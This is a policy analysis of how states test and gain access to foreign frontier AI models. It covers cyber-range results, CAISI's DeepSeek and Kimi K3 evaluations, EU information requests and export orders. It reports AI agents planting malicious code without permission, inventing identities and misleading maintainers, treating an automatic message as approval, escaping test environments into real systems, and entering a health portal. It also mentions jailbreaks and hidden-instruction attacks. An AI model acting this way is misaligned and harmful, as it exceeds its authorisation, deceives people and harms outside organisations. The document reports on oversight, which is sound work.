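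AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The model has to obtain the scrambled password of an administrator in the fictional company's research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the outcome, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026) adds the number of runs.

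| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, since a model with that rate would do this only one time in twenty. But the estimate applies only to this network, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which it was easier than a real one. Nobody was watching for intruders, an important Windows protection was off, and a badly configured router let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, and AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance with them on.

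The timing also limits how another host could use the result. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. By the time an official in country B read the British findings, the model would have been in her hospitals for about two weeks.

### A test of what GPT-6 Astra would do uninstructed

Before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, AISI also tested how the model tends to behave. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether Astra would, without permission, plant malicious code in software that other people install. The researchers used a model to write 100 scenarios, most of which put Astra in the middle of a difficult hacking exercise after earlier attempts had failed. The instructions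 named the permitted targets, but internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet and everyone on it, so Astra couldn't harm anyone. The researchers ran each scenario five times.

Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. During these attempts, Astra invented identities and sent software maintainers misleading explanations of its code. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour in early tests, it attacked outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. This fell to 4 of 49 when the researchers added a line to the instructions stating that anything not listed was out of bounds.

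Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios. Each time it received the same automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. The researchers could see this because OpenAI gave them the model's full reasoning, which ordinary users do not get.

A model's awareness that it is being tested usually makes a good result less trustworthy, but in this test it may have led to more attacks. Souly and colleagues believe the model may have attacked more readily because it thought its victims were simulated, which could explain some of what they saw. They still consider the behaviour concerning. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such attacks, were off, and the researchers think the classifiers would probably have stopped much of the behaviour.

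OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the same model, describing Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's findings can both be correct, because OpenAI sampled ordinary work and AISI looked for misbehaviour in unusually tempting situations. A host that read only OpenAI's comparison would have expected Astra to be safer than Sol in all of those situations too. This is the best example so far of a foreign examiner finding something by using a different test instead of repeating the developer's.

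AISI has also tested models with their safeguards on, which is closer to what users get. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government release from December 2025, reports that testers found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system. The time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The need for hours of expert work will deter casual users but might not deter a determined criminal.

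Testing can be dangerous. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had given the agents open internet access to make the test realistic. According to AISI, the agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. A host that inspects a model with its safeguards off takes on some of the developer's duty to contain it.

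### American tests of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cooperation of its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, because the company had published the model's weights. CAISI ran them on cloud machines with the settings DeepSeek recommends. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026) reports that it first reproduced the company's own score on a public science test to make sure that its set-up was not lowering the model's performance. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested a gap of about two months.

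The scores below show where the two accounts part. GPT-5.5 was the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Test | Who can see the questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | A limited group | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | CAISI only | 78% | 44% |

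DeepSeek may have trained its model, deliberately or not, on questions like the public ones. The public tests may also be too easy to separate strong models, since two models that both score above 90% must be within 10 points of each other. In either case, the developer's figures would have misled B, and B could have found this out without anyone's consent.

An earlier American report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), dealt more with safety. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work, for example by sending phishing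 emails. Part of these gaps may come from filters around the closed American models rather than from the models themselves. That difference matters to an engineer who could add filters to DeepSeek's model, but not to a hospital choosing between the two services.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes reported on 23 July. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

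| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
| Tasks in which the model took full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

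ExploitBench gives a model a known weakness in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting it. Kimi K3 earned its 32% for intermediate stages and never reached the final stage. But it completed the full attack on The Last Ones once, which shows that it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled, so the comparison measures ability and can't show whose safeguards are better. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, raise the same objection and add that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error because it depends on one benchmark.

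The release could still have been stopped before Moonshot published the weights, but neither institute had any authority over a company in Beijing. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released them under a licence that lets others run the model on their own machines. After that, even Moonshot could not have recalled the weights, because nobody has a full list of the people who hold them, and those who want the model for attacks would ignore a request to delete it. B could still forbid its own hospitals and cloud companies to use Kimi K3, which would reduce accidents but do little to stop criminals.

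### Joint exercises and conflicting results

UK AISI and CAISI have both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, but their estimates of how far it trails the frontier differ. CAISI estimates about eight months, while UK AISI's list of publications gives four to seven months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Both estimates are defensible, and they are based on different tests. CAISI combined five fields, including mathematics and natural science, while UK AISI tested only hacking, using 70 short tasks with five attempts at each.

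The international network of institutes has tested models jointly to learn why such results diverge. In a pilot in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore's institute then led an exercise with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. In that exercise, the safeguards of the two open-weight models and the automated graders were more reliable in some languages than in others. These differences support the worry that A's tests could miss faults that affect only B's patients. They also mean that B can't simply translate A's questions and rely on the same grading program.

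A third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Members used it mainly to work out how to run such tests, so it produced no ranking that a regulator could use. In late 2024, Britain and the United States also jointly tested two closed models before release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The network has not settled how its members should report results. According to UK AISI, members could not agree at a December 2025 meeting in San Diego on how flexible a common report template should be.

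Most of this work concerns models rather than the systems built on them. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that tests should fit a system's setting and reflect how people actually use it. For B, that would mean testing the hospital's version, with its instructions and filters, on questions that doctors ask.

### How many states could do this

Running a test costs little. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated company network at about £65. The main expense is paying people to design the tests, which quickly become outdated. AISI had expected no public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026. Less than two months after the Kimi K3 assessment, OpenAI reported a perfect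 score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, although it suspected that the model remembered some of the weaknesses from its training.

Few governments have paid for that kind of staff. Britain gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million in 2023, and AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. The American institute that became CAISI was allowed up to $10 million for 2024, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. These starting budgets cover different periods and have since changed, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

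The number of published reports is also uneven. AISI published at least six evaluations of named foreign models between April and December 2026. CAISI published at least three reports on Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, including one jointly with AISI. CAISI's DeepSeek V4 comparison used results for 35 models. These counts understate the work of both bodies, which also test models without publishing the results. The reports also vary in scope, from a single behaviour to dozens of tasks.

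Testing a model with open weights still takes money. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about ten NVIDIA H200 chips, and running the model would take more. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. B could rent a hosted copy instead, but it would then have to establish that the hosting company was running the genuine model.

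A smaller state could start with tests that others have built. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is free, and CAISI used one of its standard agents to test DeepSeek V4. That agent's default reply is the message that GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated as permission to attack. Shared software makes testing affordable for B, but a quirk in it can affect results at every institute that uses it.

UK AISI reports that the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, then begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. B's health ministry would probably do better to spend its money on testing models with medical questions in B's own languages than on a cyber range, which AISI already has. As a customer, the ministry could also insist on a test before signing a contract, even if no law gives the state a right to one.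 In the United States, NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy.

### Results without a pass mark

The institutes measured models' abilities and tendencies, and sometimes showed that safeguards failed. They did not certify that a model complied with a law or find that a developer had broken one. A model that reaches step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones breaks no rule in Britain, the United States or China, because none of these countries has set a legal limit for performance on that test. British officials say that AISI's trends report is not meant to make policy recommendations.

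| Test | How the testers got the model | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | From OpenAI, before release | Cyber safeguards off |
| AISI: GPT-6 Astra and supply-chain attacks | From OpenAI, before release | Cyber classifiers off |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public weights on rented machines | Those trained into the model |
| AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 | Hosted version, before the weights were public | Those that came with the model |

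OpenAI adds classifiers to the public version of GPT-6 Astra and monitors the model whenever it uses tools. Zero Energy showed how much depends on these safeguards. But to judge whether OpenAI had reduced the risk enough to meet the EU's rules, an inspector would also have to attack the classifiers, check that they were running for European users and find out how the company responds to alarms.

These results can still test a developer's claims. OpenAI places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI put Astra at that level, and Zero Energy supports the decision, though only with evidence from a simulated network. If OpenAI had classified the model lower, AISI's result would have given other governments a good reason to ask why.

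Britain had no power to restrict the model, so it strengthened its own defences. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours. It expects open-weight models to reach the same ability during 2027, when no agreement with a developer could contain it. This advice is useful whoever made the model, and any host that can read AISI's report can give it.

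### Whether trade rivalry chooses the targets

CAISI tests Chinese frontier models partly because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of them. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also tasks it with assessing "adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign AI, and possible security weaknesses and foreign influence. These are legitimate concerns for a host state, but they mean that CAISI selects models by country of origin as well as by the danger they pose.

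The 2025 DeepSeek report covered prices and downloads as well as safety. It concluded that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the report to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The centre has an obvious conflict of interest because it answers to a minister who promotes competing American models, and officials in B should take that into account when they consider which faults it chose to look for.

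The measurements look more careful than the minister's remarks. In 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that did not help American sales. CAISI had also committed to its tests before seeing the scores, so it could not drop the ones DeepSeek did well on.

The Kimi K3 assessment appeared in a tense week. On 17 July President Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation through a new international organisation that many see as a rival to American-led efforts, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as arguing over whose models other countries should use. The institutes also had a practical reason to hurry, because the weights were about to become public. AISI's involvement is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, since Britain has no frontier developer on the scale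 of OpenAI or Moonshot to protect and some of AISI's most alarming findings concern American models. But Britain is a close ally of the United States, and AISI depends on American companies for access to their models.

B can check some of this. ExploitBench and Kimi K3's weights are both public, so a laboratory in B, or in China, could rerun the test and dispute the 32% figure. It couldn't rerun PortBench, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 34 points below GPT-5.5, because CAISI keeps the questions private.

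## When a state was refused, lost or compelled access

Britain needed the developer's agreement and the American government's permission to test closed American models. In 2026 several governments had to manage without one or the other.

### The Commission's talks over Claude Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic was giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security companies, through its Project Glasswing programme. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public authority in Europe that had been able to test it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission could not yet demand access because its enforcement powers did not begin until August.

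On 11 May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that OpenAI had offered access to a different model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times, but these meetings had not yet dealt with access to Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model*. Regnier called the meetings "good exchanges" and would not speculate about access. When a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, he avoided the question.

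It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic refused anything. The Commission may not have made a formal request, perhaps because a refusal would have shown publicly that it could not enforce it.

OpenAI's offer may also have included less access than an inspector would want. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the company's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and the member states about a plan to give trusted organisations "access to the defensive tools" that would strengthen shared security. Someone who uses a model to find weaknesses in her own network learns something about the model's abilities, but may learn nothing about its safeguards or how the developer monitors it. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be helpful, as the Commission had said a month earlier that EU law should treat ChatGPT as a large online search engine, which would bring extra duties.

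Anthropic's reasons are less clear. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, observes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Unlike the AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute cannot fine developers.

A reporter from Politico also asked how the Commission would protect a model it received, since a leak could put a powerful hacking tool in the wrong hands. Regnier promised precautions where necessary but gave no details. The Commission had not decided who would receive OpenAI's model. It was considering the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the department responsible for digital policy. A developer could reasonably want to know who would receive its model and how it would be protected before handing it over.

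Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA by June. ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act, so the offer fits RUSI's observation about regulators. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at the time that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. Until then, the companies chose which model to offer, to whom, and for what purpose.

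### The American order of 12 June

Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos on 2 June, partly, according to RUSI, to make amends with European organisations. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

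The government acted under export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from rivals, and cited technologies essential to national security. It also disagreed with Anthropic about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that it feared adversaries could use.

The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for all customers worldwide to avoid the difficulty of complying. A company that sells access over the internet usually knows a customer's email address and payment details but not their nationality, and a single business account may have hundreds of users.

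Whether the order was sensible depends on its purpose. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can, so nationality is a poor guide to who might misuse the model. It makes more sense as a criterion if the aim was to deny a rival state a powerful tool. Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the US defence department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government had designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. RUSI regards the order as part of a wider effort by Washington to show that it can control frontier AI through economic pressure. The security concern may still have been real, but no foreign government could check it.

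If country A issued such an order, the official in country B would lose both the use of the model in her hospitals and her ability to inspect it on the same day. Travelling to A would not help, because she would still be a foreign national there. The order's wording could also stop B's experts from testing the model in a sealed room, even if they never saw the weights. Some of the engineers best able to answer her questions might lose access too.

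Foreign authorities decided for themselves when to ground the 737 MAX and when to let it fly again. But the home state of a closed AI model can withdraw it everywhere, and a host state that considers the model safe can't keep it in service.

Days after the order, the G7 leaders met in Evian, France, where President Macron met separately with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to RUSI, the European leaders met Trump and the AI companies but did not discuss the order. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security, and the White House and the company started work on a framework for judging how serious a model's flaws are. Washington later relaxed the restrictions.

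That framework also matters to hosts. If the White House and a developer agree on which flaws justify a suspension, whether B's hospitals keep a model could depend on terms B had no part in setting. B might tolerate a flaw that the White House would not, or the reverse.

Customers can ask their suppliers for some protection. In 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. This promise helps, but a court case can take months, and a hospital would need a suspended service back the same morning.

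RUSI expects the episode to push other countries towards building their own models or using open-weight ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a British frontier model. No foreign government can switch off downloaded weights, so they solve the problem of 12 June, but B would have to supply its own filters and monitoring. If B built its own model, it would become a home state and face the same temptation to be lenient towards a national champion.

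### Britain's early access

On 11 October 2026 the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but had since reversed this decision. A Reuters summary of the report, published by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), named OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

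The evidence for both the request and its reversal therefore comes from press reports, mainly one newspaper's account. Reuters mentioned no law or formal order behind the request and gave no reason for it.

The dates of the institute's published tests provide a limited check on the Telegraph's account. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release in September, so any request from Washington either came later or did not prevent that test. It also tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release in November, about a month after the reported reversal. The second test is consistent with the Telegraph's account, but it could equally have happened if Washington had made no request.

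If the account is right, a request was enough to put Britain's early access at risk. A developer that had seen Anthropic lose two products in June would have had good reason to comply, and might also have wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer. The June executive order already gives the American government a voluntary preview of models above a classified threshold before any other trusted partner gets one. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's powers, which are set out in published law. British officials can't know which models the American government is looking at first, or for how long.

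Such a request could also have a downside for the United States. Without early access, a foreign institute could not make a discovery like the British one about GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks until the public had the model.

Reuters described the reversal as a sign that Washington was becoming more open to international work on AI safety. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Britain's access is still voluntary, however, and this administration or the next could again ask developers to stop providing it.

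### The first formal requests from the AI Office

The EU was the first of these governments to use a legal power over foreign developers. Its AI Office sent them questions three weeks after the EU's enforcement powers began.

The requests went out on Monday 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) both give that date, and Mätzler is well placed to know because his firm represents AI developers in the EU. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August, but Virkkunen had already said that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

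Euractiv and Mondaq describe two sets of questions.

| | Safety and security | Copyright and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Who received them | Developers including some of those with the most advanced models | More than 30 companies |
| What they asked | How developers prevent theft of the model by people or by AI; how much access outside evaluators get; what developers do with outside safety advice; how they monitor a model after release | How the company complies with EU copyright rules, and a summary of its training data |

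The companies in the second group had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them. A company that received no request may therefore have been cooperating well, but outsiders can't tell because the Commission has not named the recipients. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab48 (2026) reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* that they included Chinese companies.

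The question about outside evaluators is particularly useful to a host because developers often announce that independent experts tested a model without saying how much access those experts had. The Commission can now require developers to answer it.

The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step that could lead to a formal investigation. The AI Act requires developers to answer, but Euractiv reports that the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a developer that ignores the first.

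The companies replied, and in early November the AI Office was still analysing their answers. On Friday 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved, and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen described these questions in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

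Earlier coverage makes the sequence less clear. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) already described the EU as investigating both companies over their agents' attacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that article on a site that tracks AI agent incidents, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But Virkkunen's remarks at the time concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August requests. Most likely, Euronews was describing those requests and the detailed questions about incidents came in November.

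Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A fine for withholding information does little here, because a developer can't report an event it hasn't noticed. The Commission would need to know whether the company's monitoring would detect such an event, which is hard to judge from written answers.

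Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The agents escaped during tests, so a developer could rely on the Act's exclusion for pre-market testing, but Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission's argument is stronger for a model already on sale in Europe, because its developer has continuing duties to manage its risks. Both companies reported incidents, which suggests that they preferred not to contest the point for now.

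No evaluation of a model under the AI Act had become public by early December. In November Virkkunen said that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations are also possible. So the EU had compelled written answers but, as far as the public knew, not access to a model. Its strongest inspection powers, including the power to demand weights, remained untested.

The pace is a concern because more than ten weeks passed between the first requests and the additional questions. During that time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards. If the AI Office had gone on to evaluate a model, it would have had to choose between the one involved in an incident and the one Europeans were using by then.

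The AI Office also has few staff for this work. In mid-2026, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. It can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Businesses that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and whistleblowers have a separate reporting tool. These channels could help because a hospital software company may notice a sudden change in a model long before the AI Office does, and an employee may know about a change that no customer could see.

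The AI Office has stronger powers over some AI products. According to Mondaq, when a company builds a system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can interview people and inspect the company's premises. This could let it examine filters and system instructions as well as the model. It still couldn't enter an office in California without American consent, but a company with staff in Dublin couldn't easily ignore an inspection there.

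### An agent in an Australian health portal

A state can also need information about a model that nobody on its territory chose to use. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia learned of this months later and then opened an inquiry.

Such a delay makes an inquiry harder. If a portal keeps its access records for 90 days and the government learns of an intrusion after 150, investigators have to ask the developer what the agent looked at, with no records of their own to check the answer against. The developer has the agent's logs and can explain the agent's instructions, but it may also be liable for what it finds.

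Even if Australia had accepted an American certificate for the model, or tested the model itself, it would still have needed somebody to tell it about the intrusion. A duty to report incidents to the home state would help only if the home state passed the reports on. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents directly to its AI Office, but Virkkunen's complaint about learning from the press shows that such a duty can leave gaps.

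A practical remedy for B would be a contract or law requiring developers to notify the affected state within days and preserve the agent's logs. B's investigators could then examine those logs while their own records still existed. They would still need a way to find incidents the developer missed, such as checking the portal itself for unusual activity.

### Attempts at a common rule

Several groups of governments have tried to make access less dependent on individual companies and the US government. Ministers from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a statement on timely access to frontier models. But a ministerial statement gives an institute no enforceable right against a developer, and the Telegraph's report suggests that even close allies can lose early access.

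In September, 21 countries and the European Commission went further and called for mandatory tests before release. They were responding to cases in which AI systems had escaped safety tests and entered real computer systems. Stanciuc reported that they also wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, which would address the problem Australia had. They asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds.

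The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore were among the signatories. Britain, France, Japan, India, the United States and China did not sign at first. The call therefore had strong support from states that use frontier models but much less from states that could compel the leading developers. If every signatory passed a law requiring tests before release, an American developer would face the same requirement across a large combined market, which might be enough to change its behaviour. But if each wrote its own test, the developer would face the repeated inspections that mutual recognition is supposed to avoid.

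France, which hosted the G7 summit in June, made its own proposal in the group, but the United States did not join. The G7 would have been a convenient place to settle the matter because it includes the home state of most leading developers and several of their largest markets. Without the United States, the other members could coordinate their demands as host states, but they could not promise that a developer would be free to meet them. The order of 12 June had shown how quickly an American decision could prevent a developer from doing so.

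Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's coming presidency of the G20, which includes China and India. Britain has more experience of testing foreign models than almost any other host, but much of that experience depends on American goodwill, so Britain may be cautious about demanding more than Washington will accept.

The United States and China have a separate exchange on how they test models. Shared methods could help Beijing check an American report on a Chinese model, and vice versa. They might also help B, which could compare reports from two governments that have little reason to protect each other's companies. But the exchange does not let either side examine the other's closed models. The two countries also test for different things. China's rules for public chatbots put political content first, while the American centre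 has concentrated on hacking and other security risks.
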